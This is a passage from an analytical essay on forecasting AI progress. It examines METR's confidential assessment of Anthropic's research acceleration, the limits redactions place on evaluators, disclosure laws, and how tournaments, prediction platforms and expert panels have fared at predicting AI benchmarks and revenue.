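Companies privately hold much of the evidence that would show which camp is right, especially on whether AI is speeding up AI research. Both camps agreed in Asterisk that information about capability trends should reach the public quickly. Adversarial collaboration can't make companies disclose it, but if the camps record their conflicting predictions in advance, a later disclosure can test them.

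Suppose A gives a 60% chance that AI will do most AI research by the end of 2028, and B gives 10%. They pick an undisclosed figure, which is how far a company's best internal model leads its best public one on the Epoch Capabilities Index at the end of 2026. They agree to call the lead large if it exceeds 8 points, about five months of progress at the recent pace. Then each writes down the following.

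| | A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the lead is large | 80% | 20% | |
| Forecast now | 60% | 10% | 50 points |
| Forecast if the lead is large | 65% | 26% | 39 points |
| Forecast if it isn't | 40% | 6% | 34 points |

Each forecaster's conditional forecasts, weighted by the probability they gave the crux, must average to their original forecast. For A, 0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 40% gives the original 60%. (Rosenberg and colleagues had to drop 13 answers, 2% of the total, that broke the rules of probability.) The gap between A and B narrows whichever way this crux resolves. If the company later publishes a large lead, A's forecast of it earns a Brier score of 0.04 and B's earns 0.64, and everyone can see whether B moves to 26%. Without the written record, B could say that the lead was no surprise, or that it didn't matter.

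A and B should also agree beforehand on how to update if the company publishes nothing. Suppose both think it would publish a small lead 80% of the time but a large one only half the time, because a large lead would alarm regulators. If nothing appears, B's probability of a large lead should rise from 20% to 38%, and B's main forecast should rise from 10% to about 14%. An arbiter with confidential access could give both sides better evidence by telling them only whether the lead exceeded 8 points.

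METR's November 2026 estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before is the kind of figure that could have tested rival forecasts, but it is a fair test only of people who had forecast it in advance.

### Limits of the method

The 2024 study's organisers picked participants who disagreed strongly, and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended many of the concerned group. This is a sensible way to get good arguments from both sides, but the medians don't show how common either view is. With 11 people a side, the ranking of many cruxes could also be due to chance. Still, people who agree to spend weeks talking to their opponents are probably more open-minded than most, which makes the lack of movement in their views more striking.

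The size of the gap also depended on how the main question was worded. At the end of the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the concerned group's forecast of existential catastrophe was more than 150 times the sceptics'. For a wider set of bad outcomes before 2100, the concerned group's forecast was less than five times as high, at 35% compared with 7.6%.

A more serious problem is that events by 2030 may be weak evidence about 2100, and the cruxes that matter most may resolve too late. The concerned group's most informative question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. They gave this a median 43% chance and the sceptics gave it 2%. Even if it happened, ten of the 22 would raise their risk forecasts, eight would lower them, and four wouldn't change them.

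*The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, from an adversarial collaboration between proponents of rival theories of consciousness, warns that a test on which every theory makes a prediction may not be central to any of them. This objection is weaker for capability trends, where the main question may take two years to resolve but a useful crux may resolve within months. For longer-range questions, researchers can ask all forecasters to assume the same scenario, as *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) did with rapid AI progress. This separates disagreement about how fast AI will improve from disagreement about what would follow.

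Opponents can also share a blind spot, as both groups did about the mathematics problems. Agreement between people who usually disagree can be weaker evidence than it seems, because they may just have read the same public data. Asking about undisclosed figures helps, because people then have to say what they don't know.

Asking forecasters for a range can help show what they disagree about. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* gives the example of a die that certainly has a star on one face and may have stars on three others. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and could be as high as 4/6. Two forecasters might agree on both numbers and still give very different single probabilities. Their dispute is then about how to handle ignorance, and resolving a crux about AI will not settle it.

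## Outside evaluators who see confidential data

Forecasters can agree to test their views against a figure that a company keeps private, but someone with access has to read it. METR did this at Anthropic in 2026, and its assessment is the best evidence so far of how much forecasters miss by using only public scores.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October and published it on 5 November. A news summary, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes measures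 of pretraining and reinforcement learning, benchmark scores for internal models, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model.

According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic could decline individual requests but still gave METR more access than METR had expected. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. It worked from records and interviews, so its analysis uses internal scores that Anthropic measured. This kind of review can catch a company that describes its data misleadingly, but it is less likely to catch a flaw in the tests that produced the data.

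### The slope estimate

METR measured progress mainly on the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. METR compared how fast scores rose after October 2025 with their rate from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
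| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

At an estimated 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic made nearly two years of its earlier progress in one year. But the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to fit. METR also tried different assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed and got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the wider range better reflects the uncertainty. At its lower end, Anthropic's progress was only about 10% faster than before.

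The estimate is a ratio, so it also depends on the earlier pace. METR gives an unusually slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 as one reason the estimate could be too high. If scores now rise by 29 points a year, that is 1.9 times an earlier pace of 15.5 points, which *Over eight months of progress in two* gives as Anthropic's own figure in the spring. It is only 1.6 times an earlier pace of 18 points, and 1.4 times a pace of 21 points.

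METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4 across all developers. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 is too high an estimate of the speed-up. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case its scores are probably the better guide to real progress. The published data isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

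The overall judgment of "about twice" also drew on evidence that the public can't see, and METR's team was not unanimous about it.

### Adding the unreleased models

Someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and then gone back to its old pace. Mowshowitz was always sceptical of that reading but says it was a valid claim at the time.

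A forecast depends heavily on whether Mythos Preview was a one-time jump or part of a lasting change in pace. Its score was about 161, as read from Anthropic's spring chart. If it was a one-time jump and the old pace of 15.5 points a year then resumed, the best score a year later would be about 177. If the pace had permanently risen to 1.9 times the old one, the best score would be about 190. The gap between these forecasts is almost a year of progress at the old pace.

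Including the internal models made a lasting change look more plausible than a single jump. The estimate changed little, from about 1.7 in the document Anthropic published with its latest Haiku model to about 1.9. The larger gain was that it became more stable. In the spring, the whole acceleration had come from one new model, and the size of the acceleration had depended heavily on where the new trend line began.

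METR also learned when each model became available to most Anthropic employees. These dates put released and unreleased models on one timeline and remove the release lag that can flatten a public trend. A chart of public record-setters would also leave out models that are never released. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that Anthropic's August risk report disclosed one such model, an internal system called Model 2 that the company has no plans to ship.

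All of this describes one company. Nobody has published the same series for OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for a majority of the speed-up, perhaps 80%. On a simple reading, if Anthropic's pace went from 1 to 2, AI supplied 0.8 of the increase, and the pace would have reached about 1.2 without it.

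That 80% is a subjective estimate, and METR calls it substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more of them. In informal Slack polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The polls also measure how fast staff work, not how much progress they make, since ten quick experiments can produce nothing worth keeping and a well-designed one may have to wait for a training run.

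AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training fully on its own. Researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it could soon, and METR gives this as one reason the true acceleration could be higher than its estimate: automation may be closer than it looks.

Anthropic's benchmarks also limit the whole assessment. They are increasingly saturated, which makes progress on them harder to measure, and they consist of well-specified tasks, so METR is unsure how far gains on them carry over to open-ended work.

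### Rules for withheld evidence

Anthropic could redact any non-public information. In return, METR could say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers.

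METR could not describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what they covered, so it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The withheld evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

This table is useful to a forecaster despite the missing numbers. It shows that Anthropic has estimates of its algorithmic progress and chose not to publish them. Outsiders can't tell whether the numbers are high or low, because Anthropic would have the same competitive reason to hide them either way. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the hidden case for acceleration is stronger than the public one. That may be so, but METR also found much of the hidden evidence ambiguous.

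Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, wrote in a post reported by AP that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them by saying the redacted information was commercially sensitive.

The terms of these reviews have varied. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, from May 2026, covers what Anthropic's February risk report said about AI automating research. It notes that Anthropic relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that it did not publish, and that METR did not review whether leaving them out was appropriate. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Anthropic could veto publication altogether of the October review of its claims about misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims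 their developers did not intend), according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

| METR's review | What METR worked from | What stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Automated research, Anthropic (May 2026) | Anthropic's report and some non-public material | Internal evidence that Anthropic only summarised |
| Four-company pilot (February to March 2026) | Participation by all four companies | Nothing important to the conclusions, except where METR noted it |
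| Misalignment, Anthropic (October 2026) | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Nothing in METR's review |
| Acceleration, Anthropic (November 2026) | Internal data and about fifteen interviews | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The reviews with the deepest access had the heaviest redactions. A review without redactions may have contained little that a rival would want, so forecasters can't take the lack of redactions as a sign of openness.

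A veto is worse for forecasters than redaction. If a company can block whole reviews, the published ones may be a flattering selection, and outsiders would not know how many it had blocked. Anthropic did not use its veto in October, even though METR called the company's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR had also seen examples, missing from the public version, that led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

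### Two versions of one risk report

Anthropic's risk report, published on 14 August and covering the period up to 15 July, allows a direct comparison between public wording and private data. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...", and that Claude wrote a large majority of the code merged into its production systems.

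METR read the private version, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

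The public sentence was accurate, and Anthropic's belief that its estimate was on the high side gives some support for the wording. But the sentence left out how close the estimate was to 2 and how unsure the company was. A reader told only "significantly faster, but less than 2" might reasonably have guessed 1.5. If research speed carries straight over to capability scores, a forecast based on 1.5 would be about 7 points lower after a year than one based on 1.97. That gap equals nearly six months of Anthropic's earlier progress.

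The number 2 mattered because Anthropic had based a safety threshold on it. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the threshold is crossed when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase is plausibly due to AI rather than to more compute or other inputs. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. Cotra concluded from the published part alone that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

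Anthropic told investors in early November that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. Someone following only the company's public statements would have seen it go from below the threshold to past it in under three months, but METR's figure suggests it was already very close in August. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how many forecasters reconsidered their timelines after METR's assessment.

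Outsiders did have other evidence, including the figure in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that code shipped per engineer had reached eight times the 2021–2025 average. In July, Kwa (2026) argued in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* that this implied coding agents alone had more than doubled individual researchers' output, although others at METR disagreed. One reader commented that if coding took half of researchers' time and every piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding could only double the amount of code. An eightfold rise therefore means either that the other work limits code output less strictly than this or that much of the extra code is worth less. Because of the second possibility, code output is a weak substitute for the figures Anthropic held back.

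### Google DeepMind's own account

In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

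*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 29 November) covers an interview with Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who called recursive self-improvement (AI that helps build its successors) a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

The two statements could both be true. AI can contribute a lot to progress without the overall pace increasing, for example if other sources of improvement are shrinking. The situation may also have changed in the weeks between the statements, or Kavukcuoglu may have used the term loosely. Google DeepMind's October account would also help explain why METR found a smaller speed-up across all developers than at Anthropic.

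An index can look steady because progress is steady or because its benchmarks are running out of room. METR has published no comparable assessment of Google DeepMind, so forecasters have no independent way to choose between these explanations. They should therefore give the October figures less weight than METR's, even though the company reported a result that did little to promote its products.

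### How far to trust the evaluator

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), written before the assessment came out, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Outside scientists will have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but they shouldn't have to trust its judgment on hard scientific questions. If evaluators published only verdicts, nobody could tell the competent ones from the friendly ones, and companies could get away with hiring the latter.

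METR's assessment meets that standard only in part.

| METR's finding | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|
| AECI scores are rising about 1.9 times as fast | Read the points off the published chart and refit the line, but not rerun the tests |
| Other analysis choices give 1.1 to 2.9 | Decide which assumptions seem reasonable |
| Faster growth in compute is not the cause | Trust METR's reading of internal data |
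| AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up | Trust METR's judgment |
| No bottleneck is yet slowing progress | Trust METR, because Anthropic redacted the analysis |

How much a forecaster should change their mind depends on how reliable they think METR is. Suppose a forecaster gave a 30% chance that Anthropic's pace had doubled, and believes that METR would report a doubling 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it were not. By Bayes' rule, a METR report of a doubling should raise the forecaster's probability to 77%. If the forecaster thinks METR would report a doubling 40% of the time when there was none, the probability should rise only to 46%.

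There are several reasons to trust METR. It took no payment from Anthropic, and METR's *Updates* announced about $71 million in new funding commitments over the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't need fees from the companies it reviews. According to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it was not confirming its own prediction. It has also criticised Anthropic in earlier reviews. In the May review, METR agreed that the risk from automated research was very low but found the evidence inadequate. It faulted the staff survey for its small sample and vague questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". This is a small example of treating missing data as a negative, the central error in forecasting from selectively disclosed data, and an outsider without the survey data might never have found it.

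However, METR depends on companies for access. It lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners, and the companies also give it free use of their models. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access. One member of the assessment team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR was right to disclose this, but evaluators and companies will keep recruiting from the same small group of experts.

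Access also depends on the company's continued goodwill. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR disclosed this, but readers can't know what the check would have found. A company that can end a check at any point could end the ones that are going badly.

Evaluators also have to protect confidential data, because a serious leak would give every company a good reason to share less. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public AI models in March and probed its systems in May. That time, they tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes they got nothing sensitive but counts both incidents as near-misses.

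### What disclosure laws will show forecasters

Laws could require some disclosure, so that it no longer depends on an invitation. METR's *Notes* include a guide to four sets of rules for developers of the most capable models.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time and is the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, beginning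 in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

Published frameworks help forecasters by fixing definitions, which forecasting platforms can use to settle questions. Anthropic's statement that it had met its acceleration threshold was informative because the company had already defined the threshold in writing. Companies can change their frameworks, though, as OpenAI did when it dropped persuasion from its own. Incident reports may occasionally reveal that a powerful internal model exists, but they mostly go to state officials, and under SB 53 California will publish only anonymised, aggregated summaries once a year.

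None of this gives forecasters the data that METR saw. SB 53 covers risks from models that companies use only internally, but developers send those assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services rather than the public. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, provided they describe and justify the redactions as far as they can. Anthropic's stated reason for its redactions in November would probably qualify. These laws require companies to publish safety plans rather than capability scores, so they don't supply the instrument that a selection model needs either.

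Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. Forecasters would benefit only if it published its results. The Commission's powers may not extend to unreleased models, since some lawyers argue that a research exemption covers companies' internal testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026).

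Illinois's audits come closest to what METR did, because companies must give an independent auditor inside access every year. But an auditor can establish that a company followed its own safety framework without publishing any numbers that a forecaster could plot.

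## The track record of forecasting platforms, tournaments and expert panels

Few forecasters see companies' internal data, so most work from published scores. Many hope that pooling enough people's judgments will cancel out individual mistakes. Several groups have recorded pooled forecasts about AI and compared them with results. The forecasts usually underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests, and they erred in both directions on its wider effects. The large number of forecasts makes this evidence look stronger than it is, because thousands of them can concern a handful of outcomes.

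### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They answered 172 questions about periods ranging from the next few years to the end of the century, and the institute rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds, but months of debate left the superforecasters and experts about as far apart on the risk of an AI catastrophe as before.

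By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results that later occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
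| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on AI, but the climate results suggest this was because they tended to expect more change, not because they had better insight. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast had been $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters in both fields, which helped them on AI, where a great deal changed, and hurt them on green technology, where little did. Across all the resolved questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard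 deviations apart, which is not statistically significant.

Individual participants beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The participants did not individually beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change algorithm but not the trend algorithm.

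The algorithms' success is weaker evidence about AI than it seems, because many of the 38 questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. A forecaster does well on such questions by assuming no change, but that assumption would have produced terrible forecasts of MATH scores.

The organisers had also hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-term forecasts deserve more trust, but the correlations between accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero. A policymaker therefore can't settle the dispute between worried and unworried forecasters by checking who was more accurate up to 2025. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

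### The AI Digest survey

The 421 people who answered AI Digest's survey at the end of 2024 were a very different group. Most came through the website's newsletter and its posts on X. According to Epoch AI, 73% said they had some experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. They were forecasting only one year ahead, to the end of 2025.

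| Question | Value when the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

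On the benchmarks, this record is much better than the tournament's, though some of the accuracy is luck. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and its reported FrontierMath score raised the record from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. These errors offset each other, so the combined median of 40% looks almost perfect.

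The survey's worst miss was revenue, which was nearly twice the forecast. Selective disclosure contributed, because AI companies did not publish regular accounts and the organisers based their starting figure on an OpenAI number from August 2024. Epoch AI later put the true total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold from the figure shown. The same growth from $6.4 billion gives $21.8 billion, so the stale starting point explains about 40% of the shortfall. The rest came from respondents underestimating growth. Revenue rose 4.8-fold in a year, while many respondents wrote that they were extrapolating two- to threefold annual growth.

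By the end of the year, OpenAI still used three of its four risk ratings, and all three had risen. The median respondent had put the chance of a rise at 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Those forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% to each, though three questions provide only weak evidence. Epoch AI thinks the 30% forecast was too low mainly because respondents doubted that models could give useful help to novices.

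Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected them later. The later group was slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). As in the tournament, accuracy over one year gave no reason to prefer one long-run view over another.

### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where thousands of volunteers forecast questions on many subjects. Its Community Prediction is a median that favours recent forecasts. It has also published a Metaculus Prediction, which gives more weight to forecasters with good records and pushes the result away from 50% to correct for typical human caution.

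In 2023, critics cited a Brier score of 0.237 to argue that Metaculus's AI forecasts were close to chance. Metaculus staff replied that the figure came from a small subset of questions. They scored all 64 resolved yes-or-no questions in the site's AI categories and all 88 that had a numerical answer. For the numerical questions they used the continuous ranked probability score, which works like a Brier score averaged over every possible cutoff ("will the answer be below 10? below 11?").

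| | Yes-or-no questions (Brier) | Numerical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Knowing nothing | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The reply is right that 0.207 is better than the 0.25 from answering 50% to every question, but that baseline is easy to beat. Metaculus has since reported that about 70% of questions on its main feed resolve "no". If the AI questions did so at the same rate, answering 30% to every one would have scored 0.21, almost the same as the community. The Metaculus Prediction would still have been ahead. The baseline for numerical questions is also weak, because it spreads probability evenly over the allowed range. Extending the recent trend would have been a harder baseline to beat.

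The score of 0.207 doesn't show that the community forecast badly, either. A perfectly calibrated forecaster expects a score of about 0.206 on events with a 29% chance. Metaculus simulated its 64 questions on the assumption that the community was perfectly calibrated, and the score came out worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of whether AI tools make forecasters' errors more alike, gives the site's scores on historical questions in general as 0.107 to 0.126. AI questions may have been harder to predict, or the community may have been worse at predicting them, and either explanation would produce the same scores.

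The 64 questions cover subjects such as export bans, company strategy, laws and the popularity of research fields, so a good score on them would be weak evidence of skill at forecasting capabilities.

Metaculus's forecasts for the arrival of AGI get far more attention and are harder to judge. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argues that the definition sets a high bar for robotics, yet an AI could meet it without being able to do most remote jobs. The review also suggests that the site may attract people who are unusually interested in AI. In 2022, 33 superforecasters using the same definition gave a median 25% chance of AGI by 2048, a much later date than the Metaculus crowd's. The Metaculus date may move because of news about AI, new opinions about robots or a change in who is forecasting, and the single published date doesn't show which.

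Metaculus's newer tests compare professional forecasters with AI systems on questions from every field. In spring 2026, ten professionals outscored a team of the ten best bots by 1.25 points a question over 99 questions. The 95% interval ran from a lead of 4.87 points for the professionals to a lead of 2.37 for the bots. Metaculus would need more than 800 questions to be confident that a gap of that size is real. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap was 0.26 points by summer, and the Forecasting Research Institute thinks AI systems have likely reached parity with superforecasters on its own benchmark. Since 99 questions were too few to separate two teams that answered all of them, 64 questions on AI can't show much about a platform.

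### Prediction markets

On a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. A price of 70 cents for a contract that pays a dollar implies a 70% chance. The largest study so far, published in October 2026, covers about a million forecasts from the markets Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold, and from Metaculus. Tabarrok (2026) quotes its main result in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, that events given a probability of p% happened about p% of the time.

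That average obscures errors on particular subjects. Blizovsky's *Study from Tel Aviv University* (2026), an account on the Hebrew science site Hayadan, reports that the platforms consistently overestimated the chance of technology events and military conflicts, and underestimated probabilities in elections. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) also found that calibration on Kalshi and Polymarket varies with the subject and with the time left until a question settles. A platform that is well calibrated overall can therefore be badly calibrated on AI.

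The error on technology contracts is in the opposite direction to the tournament's error on AI benchmarks, but the technology category is broad and neither account reports AI separately. One plausible explanation for the difference is that many technology contracts depend on a company launching something by a deadline, and launches get delayed, whereas a high benchmark score needs only one company to do well.

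### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

It can be hard to tell why results change between one-off surveys of AI researchers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the median date for human-level AI was 2061 in a survey published in 2018 and 2047 in one from 2023. Researchers may have responded to progress, or the later survey may have reached different people. According to the review, forecasters have long tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years away, whatever the year.

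The Forecasting Research Institute designed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to survey the same people repeatedly for three years. The panel began in June 2025 with 339 experts, and the institute also surveys superforecasters and members of the public. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts took part in the second round, including 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 think-tank researchers. The panel's white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), reports that respondents took a median of 44 minutes per survey.

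Early forecasts of AI capabilities from platforms, tournaments and expert panels were too low. In a late 2025 survey, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this score came from a subset of 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. The previous leaders had already solved three between them, one each. AI capabilities did improve, but by less than the rise in the record score suggests.

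The panel's time horizon forecasts are easier to diagnose. In April and May 2026, panelists forecast the longest task an AI would complete with an 80% success rate by the end of the year. The record stood at 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes.

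The survey launched about 8.4 months before the end of December. On the old trend, with the horizon doubling every 7 months, 1.5 hours would grow to 3.4 hours in that time, which is exactly the experts' median. With METR's 131-day doubling time for models since 2023, it would grow to 5.8 hours. (Both trends are for the 50% horizon, which may not grow at quite the same pace as the one the experts forecast.) The experts may not have made this calculation, but they forecast as though the faster trend of the previous two years were about to end.

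Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives the same diagnosis of his own forecasts as a member of the panel. He had often picked numbers halfway between the old trend and the new one. In his comparison, the panel's other AI forecasts mostly fell short as well:

- Todd forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panelists' forecasts. The score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.
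- Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. It was $100 billion by July.
- Most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%.

Most forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Todd chose these examples to argue that people underestimate AI, so they are not a full scoring of the panel. Still, the misses are large, and he includes his own.

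The panel's longer-range views have moved only a little. In 2025 and 2026, panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, although their tournament forecasts had been the most cautious. They now expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expect.

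The headline AGI dates, 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, are medians that assume more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median panelist put the chance of that at 80%, so the experts' 50% chance of AGI by 2050 falls to 40% without the assumption. Their 75th-percentile date was 2065, which likewise becomes a 60% chance, so AGI becomes more likely than not around 2057. The definition is also demanding, since an AI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every desk occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

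This question also resolves according to what the panelists themselves will come to believe. That is a reasonable way to handle a concept with no agreed test, but it is easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected both its report and its announcement after readers found an error in how it had presented another question of this type, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

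### Who was wrong, and in which direction

| Kind of question | Forecasters | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
| AI test scores | Tournament, expert panel | Too low, with superforecasters lowest in the tournament |
| AI test scores, one year ahead | AI Digest respondents | Close on three of five, too low on Cybench and OSWorld |
| AI company revenue | AI Digest respondents, panel superforecasters | Too low |
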